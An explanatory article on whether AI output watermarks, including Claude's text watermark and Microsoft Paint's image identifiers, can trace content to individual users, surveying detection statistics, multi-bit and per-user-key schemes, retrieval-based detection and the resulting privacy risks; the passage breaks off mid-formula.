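# Using AI Output Watermarks to Identify Individual Users: Methods, Privacy and Free-Speech Risks, and Safeguards

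## What an output watermark is and why users fear being identified by one

An output watermark is a hidden, machine-readable pattern that an AI provider puts into the text, images or sound its models generate, so that software can later recognise the material as AI-made. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that all text from its new models would carry one. Some commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, feared that a provider able to mark text without readers noticing could also mark particular users' text differently, track what those people publish, and so help someone harass or control them. The commenter who put this most plainly hoped that someone who knew the technology better would point out a mistake.

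Anthropic denies that Claude's watermark can identify users. According to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a set of answers to users' questions, the watermark carries no identifying information and nobody can trace it to a specific person, organisation or chat. Neither the watermark nor its secret key contains anything from which one could recover information about a user. These claims describe Anthropic's present system. They don't settle whether a provider could use the technique to identify users if it wanted to, and one reply on the forum noted that nothing stops a company from changing the design later.

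Most of the public anger in August came instead from users' fear of being exposed as people who use AI at all. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a press release drafted by a person could pick up an AI signature if Claude only tidied or translated it, and City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'* reported the same complaint from Claude users. Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, though Anthropic told reporters it saw no broader trend, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, an article for IBM, called these fears misguided and noted that Google had marked Gemini's text in the same way since 2024 with almost no controversy. That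 is a fair reply to people who fear the stigma of using AI. It has little bearing on tracing, meaning the step from a found text or image to the account that generated it, because the lack of complaints about Gemini doesn't show what information a mark can carry.

Anthropic says it marks AI-generated content because the EU AI Act requires providers to do so. In July 2026 it also signed the EU's code of practice on marking, which has around 190 signatories. The company applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, and *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models as far back as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

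Few people can check any of this. The detector, the program that uses the key to judge whether a text carries the mark, is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some business customers who must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Others can register their interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that in November 2026 most people still had no way to test a text. Ordinary users therefore have to take the promise about identity on trust.

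### How the key settles a choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses a random number to pick one. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, but "sugary" is not. Readers rarely care which of the two likely words appears.

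Watermarking leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random number used to choose each word with a value computed from a secret key and the few words just before it. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the computation for each word of a finished text and check whether the words agree with the key more often than would happen by chance.

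The idea goes back to 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI. His *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* proposed a cryptographic function, with a key known only to OpenAI, that gives a number to every short run of tokens. When the model rates several next tokens as equally probable, the server picks the one that produces the highest number. A detector later adds up the numbers and checks for an unusually large total. In OpenAI's prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

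Aaronson also argued against storing everything the company's model wrote and looking texts up afterwards, because answering a query about one text might reveal how other people had been using the model. Privacy was therefore among the original arguments for watermarks, although users in 2026 feared them as a threat to privacy. The original argument assumed a mark that is the same for everybody.

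Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, the method Google DeepMind built for Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tournament between candidate words. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a random-looking number, combines the key with the last four tokens. The system uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. These scores behave like coin flips, except that anyone with the key can reproduce them. The system then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. In a full tournament, the winners are compared again over several rounds, each with new scores. Three rounds need eight candidates at the start, and the experiments mostly used 30 rounds.

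A little arithmetic on a single round shows where the signal comes from. Call a word a match if its score is 1. An unmarked word matches half the time. In the tournament, if both draws produce the same word, the score has no influence and the chance of a match stays at 1/2. If the draws differ, the winner matches unless both candidates scored 0, so the chance is 3/4. Writing $p_i$ for the model's probability of word $i$, both draws coincide with probability $\sum p_i^2$, and so

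$$P(\text{match}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

This comes to 70 percent with five equally likely words and 62.5 percent with two. When only one word fits, it stays at 50 percent, so that word adds no evidence.

Readers cannot see the watermark. A tournament between pairs returns each token exactly as often as the unmarked model would, when averaged over the possible seeds. Dathathri and colleagues also tested the method on live Gemini traffic, comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, well within statistical noise. In a smaller controlled test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in quality. This raises a privacy concern, because users also would not notice if a provider started using the watermark to identify them.

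### Counting the matches

Suppose a passage contains 100 places where the model could have chosen a different word, and the detector checks one score at each. Unmarked text would give about 50 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. If the detector finds 70, the key is a much better explanation than luck, because a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 70 or more times only about 4 times in 100,000.

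The same proportion of matches is stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text. Chance alone produces at least seven matches out of ten about 17 times in 100, but at least 35 out of 50 only about 3 times in 1,000. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives an example paragraph with eight swappable words, of which seven match the key in the marked version and four in the unmarked one. Eight words are too few to be convincing, since chance produces seven or more matches about once in 28 tries.

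The provider also has to decide how many matches are enough to flag a passage. With a threshold of 70, its detector will wrongly flag about 4 in every 100,000 unmarked passages of this length, but it will also miss nearly half of the marked ones if marked text averages 70 matches. With a threshold of 62, it will catch about 97 percent of marked passages and wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked ones. The 4 in 100,000 figure is the chance that an unmarked passage scores 70 or more. The chance that a particular passage with such a score is unmarked is different, because it also depends on how much marked text is in circulation.

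The real detector for SynthID-Text uses the scores from every round. For a text of $T$ tokens and a tournament of $m$ rounds, the basic version takes the plain average

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t),$$

where $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$ and $r_t$ is the seed at that position. With 30 rounds, 100 tokens supply 3,000 scores, and the scatter that chance produces around one half shrinks from 5 percentage points to about 0.9. The gain is smaller than those numbers suggest, because each round uses up some of the available freedom of choice and the later rounds leave a fainter trace. Anthropic has not published its own settings or thresholds, as Every notes.

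Watermarks are hard to embed in code and factual statements, which leave few free choices of wording, and in proofread text, which contains mostly the human writer's words. Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, a policy statement from the time of Claude 2, said that marking text below a certain length might prove intractable, and short passages are still difficult to mark. Light editing usually leaves part of the pattern in place, while a complete rewrite removes it. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even when all the ideas are someone else's. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably handled the text at some point, but it doesn't show who wrote it. A negative result doesn't rule out that an AI wrote the text.

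### Marks with and without a message

The count in the example indicates only whether the text came from the model. Engineers call this kind of mark a zero-bit watermark because it carries no further message. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a rival method, classifies SynthID's tournament as zero-bit. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, called the payload, which the detector reads out. The payload might be a model version, a date, or a number that stands for an account. Thirty bits are enough to number a billion accounts.

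A zero-bit watermark can still identify a user if the provider gives each account its own key, because the matching key reveals the account even though the text contains no message. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with twelve zero-bit methods, including SynthID-Text, and up to 16 simulated accounts. An observer who held all the keys, and knew which account each belonged to, ran every detector on each output and picked the account with the highest score. With every method, the observer picked the right account for at least 96 percent of outputs. Commercial chatbots have far more than 16 users, so the experiment shows that this kind of identification is possible but not how well it scales. If all accounts share one key, the observer can't tell them apart this way, because everyone's text matches equally well.

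Anthropic refers to "our key", in the singular, which is consistent with a single shared key. Such a key would make the company's promise true. But the wording is weak evidence, and Anthropic has not published the details that would settle the question.

When Claude produces a PNG, JPEG or SVG image, Anthropic attaches a different kind of mark called Content Credentials, a signed note about the file's origin that follows an open industry standard called C2PA. The note is stored in the file's metadata, the data that describes the file, and doesn't change the picture. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, and anyone can read Claude's credentials with a free checker. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format removes the credentials, whereas a text watermark is part of the text and remains when somebody copies and pastes it. Anthropic says that neither its credentials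 nor its watermark includes identifying information. Other companies' marks may include it, even if they follow C2PA or are called watermarks. Images from Microsoft's AI tools, for instance, carry identifiers.

A provider already knows what each account has generated and could hand over those records without hiding anything in the text, so one objection on Hacker News was that watermarks make no difference. That is a good objection as far as the provider's own records go, but Aremu and colleagues answer that logs stay with the provider, whereas a watermark remains in the output after it leaves the service. Anyone who has the detectors and the list of keys can then repeatedly attribute texts found anywhere, without going back to the account. A mark that is identical for every user can't link a text to an individual in this way, though the provider's logs may still identify the user.

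We can conclude very little about a user's privacy from the fact that their output is watermarked. Their privacy depends on how their output differs from other users', who can read that difference, and what records connect it to an account and the account to a name. Anyone assessing a particular system has to determine whether someone could trace an output to a person, and by what steps.

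## Where the link between an output and a person is kept

Tracing an output to a user requires information that differs between users. A provider can embed that information in the output, keep it in its own records, or split it into two parts that identify a user only when combined. This choice determines who can trace an output and what the provider would have to erase to make tracing impossible. Most systems use one of five designs or combine two of them.

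| Design | In the content | In the provider's records | What must go to break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all users | The same kind of pattern for everyone | The shared key | Nothing in the mark; only any stored chats |
| Account number as payload | The account number | The key that reads the mark, and the account list | The account's entry in the list, or the key |
| Per-user keys | A pattern made with that account's key | A list of keys and their accounts | That account's key and any means of recomputing it |
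| Random request identifier | A number that means nothing by itself | A table that joins the number to an account | The row in the table and every log that repeats it |
| No mark, stored outputs | Nothing | A copy of every output, with its account | The copies, or the account names beside them |

When the content carries an account number, erasing the account from the list doesn't remove the number from texts the user has already generated. Anyone who can read the mark can still group those texts together and, if the user published one of them under a real name, attribute the rest to that person. Per-user keys have the same weakness for as long as the key exists. A provider that computes each key from a master secret and the account number can also recreate a key after erasing it.

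A random request identifier avoids this because every generation gets a new number. Once the provider has erased the row and its copies in logs and backups, the number cannot be traced to a person. Even the provider then cannot tell from the marks that two pictures came from the same person.

### Searching stored outputs instead of marking them

The idea of searching old outputs comes from work on paraphrasing. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reword AI-generated passages and found that this defeated most detectors. In one test on long answers to questions, a watermark detector caught every original answer but only 55.8 percent of the most heavily reworded ones. But the rewording hardly changed the meaning, so a provider that had kept every output could search its records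 for text with a similar meaning.

They called this retrieval-based detection. The provider turns each output into a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores it. When someone submits a text, the provider turns that into a vector $\mathbf{y}'$ as well and looks for the closest match:

$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}.$$

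An identical text scores 1. If the score passes a threshold, the provider reports that its model wrote the text. A simpler search, which ranks stored outputs by the words they share with the submitted text, worked even better, catching 97.8 percent of the heavily reworded answers. Both this figure and the 55.8 percent come from thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written texts.

The method held up fairly well in larger collections. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate for reworded passages fell from 98.3 to 97.3 percent on text modelled on books and from 90.0 to 80.4 percent on text modelled on Wikipedia. It did much worse on short passages, finding fewer than a quarter of the reworded texts when it had only 20 tokens to search for, and it needed about 50 to work well. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*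 (2023), a survey, cites a finding that five rounds of rewording can cut the accuracy of retrieval by 75 percent, though the text may no longer mean the same thing by then.

Krishna and colleagues wanted the service to return only yes or no, and only to trusted users such as teachers, because searching everyone's outputs could expose private information in them. But the service must find the closest stored output before it can return a result. If the provider keeps an account name with each output, the same search also traces the text to an account.

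A similar search is possible for pictures. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's image watermark, describes storing a fingerprint of each generated picture, a short numerical summary that stays similar when someone edits the picture. Storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so the paper concludes that a provider needs retention rules, such as keeping fingerprints only for a set period. These reasons are practical, but such a rule would also prevent searches from finding older pictures.

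### Microsoft Paint and Photos

Microsoft's image tools show how a request identifier works in practice. The software developer Xusheng Li (2026) reverse-engineered two Windows programs in August for *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*. Li had noticed that the file for Paint's optional visible watermark, a small Copilot logo, was far too large for that job. The file also contained a function for an invisible watermark, which the logo setting does not control.

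When a user asks Paint for a picture, the program first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns a revised prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte number that is practically unique. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, a model on the user's machine then generates the picture. Paint writes the GUID into the pixels before showing the picture. If this fails, Paint reports an error and does not show the picture.

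CyberInsider, a security news site, gives more details of Li's analysis. The server labels the GUID watermarkId and sends a separate identifier for the prompt. Paint also writes the watermarkId into the picture's Content Credentials, where anyone who inspects the metadata can read it. If someone strips the metadata, the watermarkId remains in the pixels. Photos uses the same kind of mark but seems able to continue if the marking fails.

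Paint adds two bytes to the GUID before writing it: a fixed marker at the start and a checksum for detecting damage. That makes 144 bits, and the program requires room for at least three copies of each bit, which can be compared when the mark is read. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag*, the mark altered 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 test picture, or about 74 percent, though not visibly.

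The Content Credentials list InvisMark as the marking method, which Microsoft researchers had published two years earlier (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two neural networks together. An encoder takes a message and a shrunken copy of a picture and produces a faint layer of changes, which the system enlarges and adds to the original. A decoder learns to read the message back. In the last stage of training, the researchers repeatedly checked which distortions caused the most reading errors and trained the networks on the two worst.

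Xu and colleagues first tested 100-bit messages on 1,800 pictures, half of them AI-generated. After compression, rotation, cropping and eleven other changes, the decoder still read at least 97 percent of the bits correctly. A database lookup, however, works only if every bit of the identifier is correct. In a test with a longer message, the decoder read 97.7 percent of the bits after the AI-generated pictures were compressed. At that rate, if bit errors were independent, an unprotected 128-bit number would be read correctly only about one time in 20. The researchers therefore put a 128-bit number into a 256-bit message and used the remaining bits for error correction. They recovered the whole number from 92.7 percent of the compressed pictures, their worst result, and from nearly all pictures after most other changes.

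These results may not apply to Paint. Li found a 144-bit message with repeated bits and a simple checksum, which doesn't resemble the neural encoder and error-correcting code in the research paper. Paint's watermark shares a name with the published one but may be more or less robust. The researchers could erase the published mark with AI tools that rebuild a picture, though this visibly reduced the picture's quality. They could also copy the mark from one picture to another, where the decoder still read 97.6 percent of the bits. A lookup could then lead to the record of someone who had nothing to do with the second picture.

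### Does Paint's mark name a user?

News reports disagreed about what Li had found. Office Watch called the GUID "a per image and per user tracking tag". Despite the headline, an article that nicolaasjan reposted on the MalwareTips forum as *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs* said only that Microsoft could in theory identify users if it associates each prompt with the person who sent it. CyberInsider concluded that the GUID appears to be unique to one generation and does not persist for a user or device. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* warned readers not to confuse the GUID with the GDID, a Windows telemetry identifier that does stay with a device.

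CyberInsider's description fits the evidence best. A per-user tag would repeat in every picture a person made, but Paint gets a new number for each request, so two pictures from the same user share nothing an outsider could match. Office Watch is inconsistent on this point too, since it reports that the Content Credentials repeat the GUID but then says they contain nothing traceable to a user.

The GUID also has a use that requires no names. Xu and colleagues designed InvisMark for cases where a website or a user has stripped a picture's Content Credentials. A service can read the GUID from the pixels and use it to look up a stored copy of the credentials. For this, the service would need only a table linking each GUID to a picture's credentials. Xu and colleagues distinguish this purpose from identifying users, which they describe as the aim of some earlier methods.

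Microsoft could still add the names. It requires people who use Paint's on-device image features to sign in with a Microsoft account and stay connected to the internet. The same rule applies to image generation in Photos, where Microsoft also monitors prompts for abuse. When Paint's feature launched, Windows Latest's *Microsoft debuts Image Generation AI features in the Paint and Photos app* (2024) reported that the company would keep prompts, device attributes and usernames to prevent harmful content but had promised not to store the pictures. So the server that issues the GUID handles a request from a known account, and Microsoft keeps at least some data about such requests. Nobody outside the company has shown that it stores the GUID with the username, though it could easily do so.

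Office Watch also reports that Paint sends the identifier of the previous prompt with the next one. Microsoft can then connect consecutive prompts in a session, even though the pictures carry unrelated GUIDs. If its records tied one picture to an account, Microsoft could also trace the others from that session to the same account.

How long a picture made in Paint can be traced to an account depends on how long Microsoft keeps the records linking them. Its help page, *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art*, tells users about Content Credentials and online content filtering. Office Watch complained that the page omits the identifier, and asked Microsoft to state how long it keeps the connection between prompts and GUIDs and who can query it. Microsoft's general privacy statement describes the criteria it uses to decide how long to keep data. In March 2026 the company reworded those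 criteria and removed descriptions of retention periods from the sections on Bing and advertising. None of these statements tells users whether a picture made in Paint last August can still be traced to an account.

### What the size of a payload shows

Google's image watermark could also hold an identifier. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. That is slightly fewer than the 144 bits Li found in Paint, but enough for a 128-bit GUID. If Google reserved half of the bits for error correction, the remaining 68 would still be more than twice the 30 needed to number a billion accounts.

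The paper does not show that Google numbers its users. It describes other uses for the payload. Google applies one watermark to the output of many models, and the payload can show which model made a picture, so the company doesn't need a separate detector for each. When Google provides the watermark as a service, the payload distinguishes the companies that use it. Gowal and colleagues also write that the payload helps them serve different "users", which could mean partner companies or individual people. They mention that other researchers have simulated a payload with a number for each user, but they do not describe Google doing this.

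Capacity is also a poor way to tell risky systems from safe ones, because nearly all of them have enough to identify individual users. The smallest payload among the rival methods in Google's comparison is 32 bits, which could number more than 4 billion accounts. Even a mark with no payload can identify users if each has a separate key, as Aremu and colleagues demonstrated. Capacity does help if a provider can show that its mark holds only four bits and that everyone shares one key, since the mark alone could then sort users into at most 16 groups. With a 136-bit payload, an outsider has to find out what the provider puts in it.

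### If the provider already has the chats

The Hacker News objection that a mark adds nothing to the provider's own records is true of some situations and false of others.

The objection is weakest when a provider has deleted a user's chats. A search of stored outputs then finds nothing, but an account number in the text or a per-user key can still identify the user, because neither depends on the chats. A request identifier also works if the provider kept the table linking identifiers to accounts, which it might well do because the table is much smaller than the chats. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take 5 terabytes, or about 2,500 bytes per visit. A 16-byte identifier and an 8-byte account number take 24 bytes, about 1 percent as much. A provider could therefore truthfully say that it had deleted the conversations and still be able to trace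 their outputs to a user.

Microsoft may never have kept a copy of a picture made in Paint. On a Copilot+ PC, the user's own machine generates the picture. Paint then sends it to Microsoft to have its Content Credentials signed, according to Office Watch, but Microsoft has promised not to store it. Stored prompts alone would be a poor substitute for a stored copy, since many people may ask for a cat on a roof and one prompt can produce many different pictures. The GUID identifies a single request, so it allows tracing that Microsoft's prompt records could not provide by themselves.

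The objection is much stronger for edited text. Rewording damages a watermark because it replaces the words that carry the pattern, while a search by content can still find the original, as the gap between 55.8 and 97.8 percent in the paraphrasing test shows. That test used an older watermark than Claude's or Gemini's, and it measured only whether text could be traced to the model, which takes less evidence than identifying a user. For someone who rewrites AI text before publishing it, stored chats are probably the greater risk. A provider that relies on searching those chats also has a reason to keep them. Krishna and colleagues argued that detection was sufficient cause to temporarily override users' requests for deletion under EU data protection law.

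Suppose next that investigators find an anonymous leaflet and have no suspect. With a suspect's name, they could ask the provider for that person's chats, and a watermark would add little. Without a name, someone has to search every user's chats, which is feasible if the provider has a complete archive. Krishna and colleagues estimated that searching a month of ChatGPT's output would take 130 seconds on a laptop. But each provider can search only its own outputs, so the investigators would have to guess which company's model wrote the leaflet or ask them all. They would also have to accept some false matches with texts that people wrote themselves.

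Some marks ease this search more than others. The provider can read an account number directly from the leaflet. With per-user keys, it must try the keys one after another, and at a thousandth of a second each, a billion keys would take one processor more than 11 days. With a request identifier, it needs only a single lookup, which opens one user's record. This is better for other users' privacy than searching the whole archive, and it partly addresses Aaronson's earlier concern about stored outputs. The lookup also takes so little time and computing power that a provider could repeat it for every picture or text it comes across.

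The objection fails most clearly when someone other than the provider can read the mark. Aremu and colleagues pointed out that if each user has a separate key, a third party needs only the keys and the list of accounts to identify a user. If the mark carries an account number instead, a third party needs the reading key and the account list to get a name, but can group one person's texts with the key alone.

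Such third parties could realistically exist, because Gowal and colleagues describe a service in which outside companies can use both the encoder and the decoder. If the payload identified only which company a picture came from, finding the person would still require that company's records. Paint's GUID reveals even less to an outsider. Anyone can read it in the Content Credentials, but only someone with access to Microsoft's records could link it to a name.

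## How a text watermark can carry a user's identity

Giving each of $N$ accounts a unique number takes $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible IDs. A service with 100 million accounts needs 27 bits, and one with 1.2 billion needs 31. Writing out a username would take more bits. Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) estimated in *Advancing Beyond Identification* that even a five-character name needs at least 35.

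Much of the research on multi-bit text watermarks is openly meant for tracing users. *QuantileMark* (2026), for example, describes accountability as the main ethical goal, since the mark lets a provider trace disinformation to the user who generated it. It also acknowledges that this raises concerns about surveillance. The number that identifies a user is hard to fit into text, because 150 words of English come to only about 200 tokens, while even a small picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels.

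Suppose a text has 217 places where the model can choose freely, and the provider assigns seven of them to each bit of a 31-bit number. If each choice matches the correct bit 70 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of a marked text, a majority vote among the seven gives the correct bit about 87 percent of the time. But all 31 bits would be correct in only about 1.5 percent of texts. To recover the whole number nine times out of ten, the provider would need about 41 choices per bit, or about 1,270 in all, compared with about 100 to detect the same mark.

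Researchers report either bit accuracy, the share of bits they read correctly, or the match rate, the share of texts from which they recover the whole message. Guessing gives a bit accuracy of 50 percent. Tracing a user depends on the match rate.

### A separate key for every user

Per-user keys need no message, and they make good use of a short text because every word counts as evidence about a single key. But the provider has to try the keys one after another, which takes days with a billion accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) rejected the design because of this search, which the provider would have to run even to find out whether a text came from its model. More keys also make it more likely that a wrong one will match by chance.

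With some multi-bit methods, reading the watermark takes much longer as the message grows. These methods feed the message into the hash function together with the key, so every possible message produces its own pattern. Whoever reads the watermark has to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed one such method at 5 seconds for a 20-bit message and 110 seconds for 24 bits. They estimated that 32 bits would take 29,000 seconds, or about eight hours, for a single text.

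### Two keys for each bit

Cohen and colleagues found a way to build a message out of ordinary zero-bit watermarks with far fewer keys. For a message of $L$ bits, the provider creates $2L$ keys, two for each position in the message. One of the two stands for 0 and the other for 1. A service with eight accounts could number them with three bits and would need six keys:

| Position in the number | Key for 0 | Key for 1 | Key used for account 101 |
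|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | A1 | A1 |
| 2 | B0 | B1 | B0 |
| 3 | C0 | C1 | C1 |

The model writes its answer in blocks, each with enough free choices for the detector to recognise a mark. Before each block, the system picks one of the three positions at random and marks the block with the account's key for that position. For example, an answer to account 101 might use keys C1, A1, B0 and A1 in turn.

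To read the number, the provider runs the zero-bit detector on the whole text six times, once with each key. Only A1, B0 and C1 match, so the number is 101. If no block happened to use position 2, neither B0 nor B1 matches, and the provider knows only that the account is 101 or 111.

With 31 bits, the provider needs 62 keys. At a thousandth of a second each, it can try them all in about 0.06 seconds. But the text must be longer, because some positions come up several times before others come up at all. Cohen and colleagues show that with $L$ bits, the chance of missing any position after $L(\ln L + \lambda)$ blocks is at most $e^{-\lambda}$. For 31 bits and a 1 percent chance of missing one, that comes to about 250 blocks, each containing several words or more.

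### Sharing the words among the bits

Yoo and colleagues let individual tokens carry parts of the message, so the model doesn't have to write a whole block for each part. They built on a watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that divides the vocabulary into lists and makes the model favour one of them. This changes the model's probabilities, unlike the tournament in Claude and Gemini.

To encode the 8-bit account number 10011100, the method splits it into the bit pairs 10, 01, 11 and 00 and treats them as the digits 2, 1, 3 and 0. Before the model picks a token, a hash of the preceding token selects one of these four digits and divides the vocabulary into four lists, numbered 0 to 3. If the hash selects the third digit, which is 3, the system raises the probability of every token in list 3. For the next token, the hash will usually select a different digit and divide the vocabulary differently.

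To read the message, the software works out which digit each token helped encode and which list the token came from, then counts the token as a vote for that list. The list with the most votes at each position determines the digit. Deleting a sentence removes a few votes from several digits, whereas deleting a block in Cohen and colleagues' scheme may remove the only evidence for one bit.

Yoo and colleagues tested this by having LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, continue news articles for 250 tokens. They read 98.6 percent of the bits correctly with 8-bit messages, 95.1 percent with 16 bits and 87.1 percent with 32. Even at 8 bits, they misread at least one bit in 7.1 percent of texts. In a simulation with 256 users, they identified the right user in 90.5 percent of cases, with a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand.

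Editing the text reduced accuracy more for long messages than for short ones. When the researchers replaced half of each text with human writing, bit accuracy fell to 90.0 percent for 8-bit messages and 72.3 percent for 32-bit ones. Rewording by GPT-3.5 did more damage, reducing accuracy for 8-bit messages to 73.3 percent, or to only 79.5 percent when the text was doubled to 500 tokens.

The software also listed the 16 most likely messages. For 8-bit messages in unedited text, its single best guess was wrong 7.1 percent of the time, while the list missed the correct message 2.4 percent of the time. An investigator might find such a list useful, but at least 15 of the 16 accounts on it would belong to people who did not generate the text.

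### Correcting misread bits

Qu and colleagues traced many of the errors in Yoo's method to its uneven division of words among positions. With 32 positions, each should receive about 3.1 percent of the tokens. But "the" makes up 3.4 percent of a standard collection of web text, so the position assigned to words that follow "the" gets at least twice its intended share, and other positions get too few tokens. In an example with 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 23 tokens and another only 3.

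Packing several bits into each segment and assigning tokens to segments reduced the imbalance. In the same example, four segments of four bits get 48, 56, 48 and 48 tokens. The method also accounts for how common each word is when it assigns tokens.

The remaining errors tend to corrupt one whole segment and leave the others intact. Qu and colleagues therefore added a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that handles such errors well. In their standard setting, they split a 20-bit message into four five-bit segments, and the code computes two more segments from them. The software can then recover the message even if it misreads any one of the six. It tries all 32 possible values for each segment, for a total of 192 trials, whereas trying every 20-bit message would take more than a million.

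Qu and colleagues compared methods using LLaMA-2-7B, texts of 200 tokens and prompts from Wikipedia. They had to write their own version of Cohen and colleagues' scheme, whose inventors had published proofs but no program. The percentages are match rates:

| Method | 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits | Time to read 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every message | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.0 | not run | about 8 hours (estimate) |
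| Yoo and colleagues | 86.4 | 73.6 | 49.2 | 30.4 | 8.4 | 0.01 seconds |
| Cohen and colleagues | 93.2 | 88.8 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 27.2 | 0.04 seconds |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 0.6 seconds |

The code also helped the message survive edits. After someone mixed in 10 percent of other text, Qu's method still recovered 90.0 percent of 20-bit messages, compared with 32.4 percent for Yoo's. After paraphrasing, it recovered about 80 percent, 18 percentage points more than without the code. Qu and colleagues also proved that a typical 200-token text tolerates 17 insertions, deletions or substitutions with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong reading.

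These figures depend on a very strong watermark. Qu and colleagues made each favoured token about 400 times as likely relative to the others, while Yoo and colleagues used a factor of about 7. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on the writing using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Unmarked text had a median perplexity of 8.0. Yoo's method raised it to 10.2 with 24-bit messages, and Qu's raised it to 42.6. Qu and colleagues had found only a slight increase in their own tests, in which the model by default chose the most likely word at every step. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Qu's method with a weaker factor of about 20 and recovered 83.5 percent of 16-bit messages, down from the 98.0 percent in the table.

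The result for paraphrased text also looks fragile. Jiang and colleagues reworded 300-token texts with two paraphrasing programs and correctly read only 63.4 percent of the bits that Qu's method had embedded. Guessing would get 50 percent right, so at most about 27 percent of the messages could have been recovered in full. The tests used different message lengths and paraphrasing methods, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but the 80 percent figure clearly doesn't hold for paraphrasing in general.

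### Leaving the word distribution unchanged

Readers would notice a watermark that spoiled the writing. StealthInk, Jiang and colleagues' method, avoids this by keeping the model's word probabilities the same on average. It assigns tokens to positions as Yoo's method does, but each position carries one bit and it chooses words differently.

Before the model generates each token, the system uses the secret key and the last few tokens to shuffle the vocabulary. If the bit being embedded is 0, the system blocks the first half of the shuffled list, and if it is 1, the second half. It then doubles the probabilities of the tokens in the other half to compensate. With four equally likely tokens, two drop from 25 percent to zero and the other two rise to 50 percent. Each token is equally likely to land in either half, so its probability still averages 25 percent over many shuffles.

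Words are not equally likely, so the two halves of the vocabulary rarely have the same total probability. Jiang and colleagues solve this by laying the shuffled words along a line from 0 to 1, giving each word a length equal to its probability. If the blocked words occupy the stretch from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the system doubles the probability in the mirror-image stretch from $1-\beta$ to $1-\alpha$, which has the same length. It leaves probabilities unchanged where the two stretches overlap. To read a bit, the software checks which half of the shuffled vocabulary appears less often than expected.

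Jiang and colleagues want the message to contain a user ID, the time and a model ID. Including the time also helps to hide the watermark. If the message were fixed, a user who repeated a prompt would get the same skewed word choices each time, but a message that includes seconds or milliseconds keeps changing. The extra information makes the message longer, though. An account number for 1.2 billion users and the second of the year would together need 56 bits, more than the 48 in the longest message they tested.

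Their analysis also sets a lower limit on the length of text. For a message with $m$ bits at each position, they calculate that a token falls in the blocked part of the list with probability

$$q_1 = \frac{(1-p)(\beta-\alpha)}{2^{m+1}} + p(\beta-\alpha),$$

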